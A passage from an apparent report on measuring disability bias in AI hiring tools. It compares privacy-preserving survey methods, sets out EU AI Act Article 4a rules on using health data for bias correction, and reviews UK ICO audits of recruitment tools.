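This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 candidates, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if everyone had answered directly and honestly. The employer would need nearly six times as many people to match that precision.

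Measuring fairness is harder still, because the employer has to compare candidates who passed with those who failed. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 passed, and 32% of them said yes, compared with 38% of those who failed. By the formula, about 14% of those who passed and 26% of those who failed are disabled, which is 70 and 130 people. Disabled candidates therefore have a pass rate of 35%, compared with 54% for everyone else. Even a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in 20. If candidates had answered directly, the same gap would leave almost no doubt that the pass rates really differed. For a group as small as people who stutter, the standard error of the estimated group size would be almost three times the size of the group.

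The coins also protect privacy only partially. In this example, a candidate who says yes has a 43% chance of being disabled, compared with 20% for candidates in general. A US employer should not assume that using coins makes a forbidden question legal. Some candidates will misunderstand the instructions or say no whatever the coins show, and the instructions could be a barrier for people with cognitive disabilities.

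Using a trusted third party gives more precise results. Candidates tell an outside research organization whether they have a disability, and the employer sends the organization the candidates' assessment results under code numbers. The organization returns only totals, so the employer never sees an individual answer. But candidates have to believe the employer won't see their answers, and the organization holds a file that could do great damage in a data breach.

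Secure computation avoids creating a file of candidates' disability answers by splitting each answer between two organizations. "Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A disabled candidate's device sends a random number, such as 6,382, to the first organization and 3,619 to the second. The two numbers add up to 10,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10,000. Neither number alone reveals the answer. Each organization adds up its numbers for everyone who passed, divides by 10,000, and reports the remainder. If they report 4,210 and 5,860, the sum is 10,070, which leaves a remainder of 70, so 70 disabled candidates passed. The result is exact, but the two organizations could recover individual answers if they worked together. Candidates may also find the method hard to understand, and so hard to trust.

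Paid disabled testers can explain a problem when totals show only that it exists. They are not applying for the job, so their answers can't hurt their chances of being hired, and they can agree to discuss their disabilities in detail. CDT's study with 17 disabled testers showed how much such testing can uncover. If a problem affects 20% of screen reader users, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten testers who use screen readers will encounter it. If it affects 2%, the chance is only 18%. Non-disabled testers should try the same interview so that the auditor can separate accessibility barriers from faults that affect everyone.

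| Method | Who sees a person's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | The employer, but with doubt about its truth | Needs far more people |
| Trusted third party | The outside organization | A breach would expose everyone |
| Secure computation | Nobody, unless the organizations cooperate to recover it | Hard to set up and explain |
| Paid testers | The researchers, with consent | Too few people to measure rates |

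Most employers should begin with paid testers, because employers can act on the results immediately. A vendor that interviews hundreds of thousands of people could also justify the effort of secure computation.

Publishing totals can still expose individuals. If a report says that the only deaf applicant at one office failed, colleagues may know who that was. Hiding groups of fewer than 20 people helps, but someone could still identify a person by comparing two reports. If the count of disabled applicants is 24 on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, and only one person applied in between, that person is disabled. Reports should cover fixed periods, such as a year, and use rounded numbers.

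Withholding results for small groups also hides the people who may be having the most trouble. An employer with 1,000 applicants would expect about ten who stutter, which is too few for it ever to publish their results. A vendor could form a larger group by combining data from several years or many employers, but the average might then hide a problem caused by one employer's settings.

### What EU law permits

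The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026. The article allows organizations to use sensitive data, including health data, to find and correct bias, but only when "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessary", and the Parliament and the Council both raised it, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

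An organization can use health data under Article 4a only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't serve the purpose. This gives employers a legal reason to test with synthetic candidates first. If a paired test can reveal that a scorer penalizes accommodation requests, the employer doesn't need real candidates' diagnoses to check for that penalty. It may still need real data to find out whether candidates are dropping out.

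The organization must also restrict and document access to the data, explain in writing why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to rule out sending a file of candidates' disabilities to an outside auditor. An outside organization that collects the answers directly from candidates might avoid the transfer, but it would need its own legal basis for holding them. Secure computation fits the rule's aim better, although it appears unsettled whether sending another organization a meaningless random number counts as a transfer.

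The previous version of the rule covered only companies that build high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to employers that use those systems, and to builders and users of other AI systems, under the same conditions. The extension permits these organizations to test for bias but doesn't require them to. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. That concern is reasonable because many more organizations may now hold such data. But without the extension, an employer whose own settings caused bias would have had a weaker basis for investigating it.

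### What regulators have checked

No regulator appears to have published an audit that compares how hiring tools treat disabled and non-disabled candidates. The closest work is *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), which reports audits by the UK's ICO of companies that build or supply these tools, carried out with their consent. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, written by barristers, notes that providers usually measured bias by comparing groups' selection rates, often with the four-fifths rule. As the paired test shows, a scorer can satisfy that rule and still penalize people for requesting accommodations.

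The audit also left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. It therefore provides little evidence about today's AI interviewers.

The ICO's later review of employers found that they typically made adjustments for disabled people who couldn't use an automated method, often by offering a phone interview. A phone interview could suit a blind candidate whose screen reader doesn't work with a test, but it wouldn't suit many deaf candidates. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* makes clear that the findings came from voluntary engagement, not an investigation. Employers with worse practices may therefore have stayed away. A regulator could get stronger evidence without collecting any health data by sending the same synthetic candidates to every major vendor and publishing the results.
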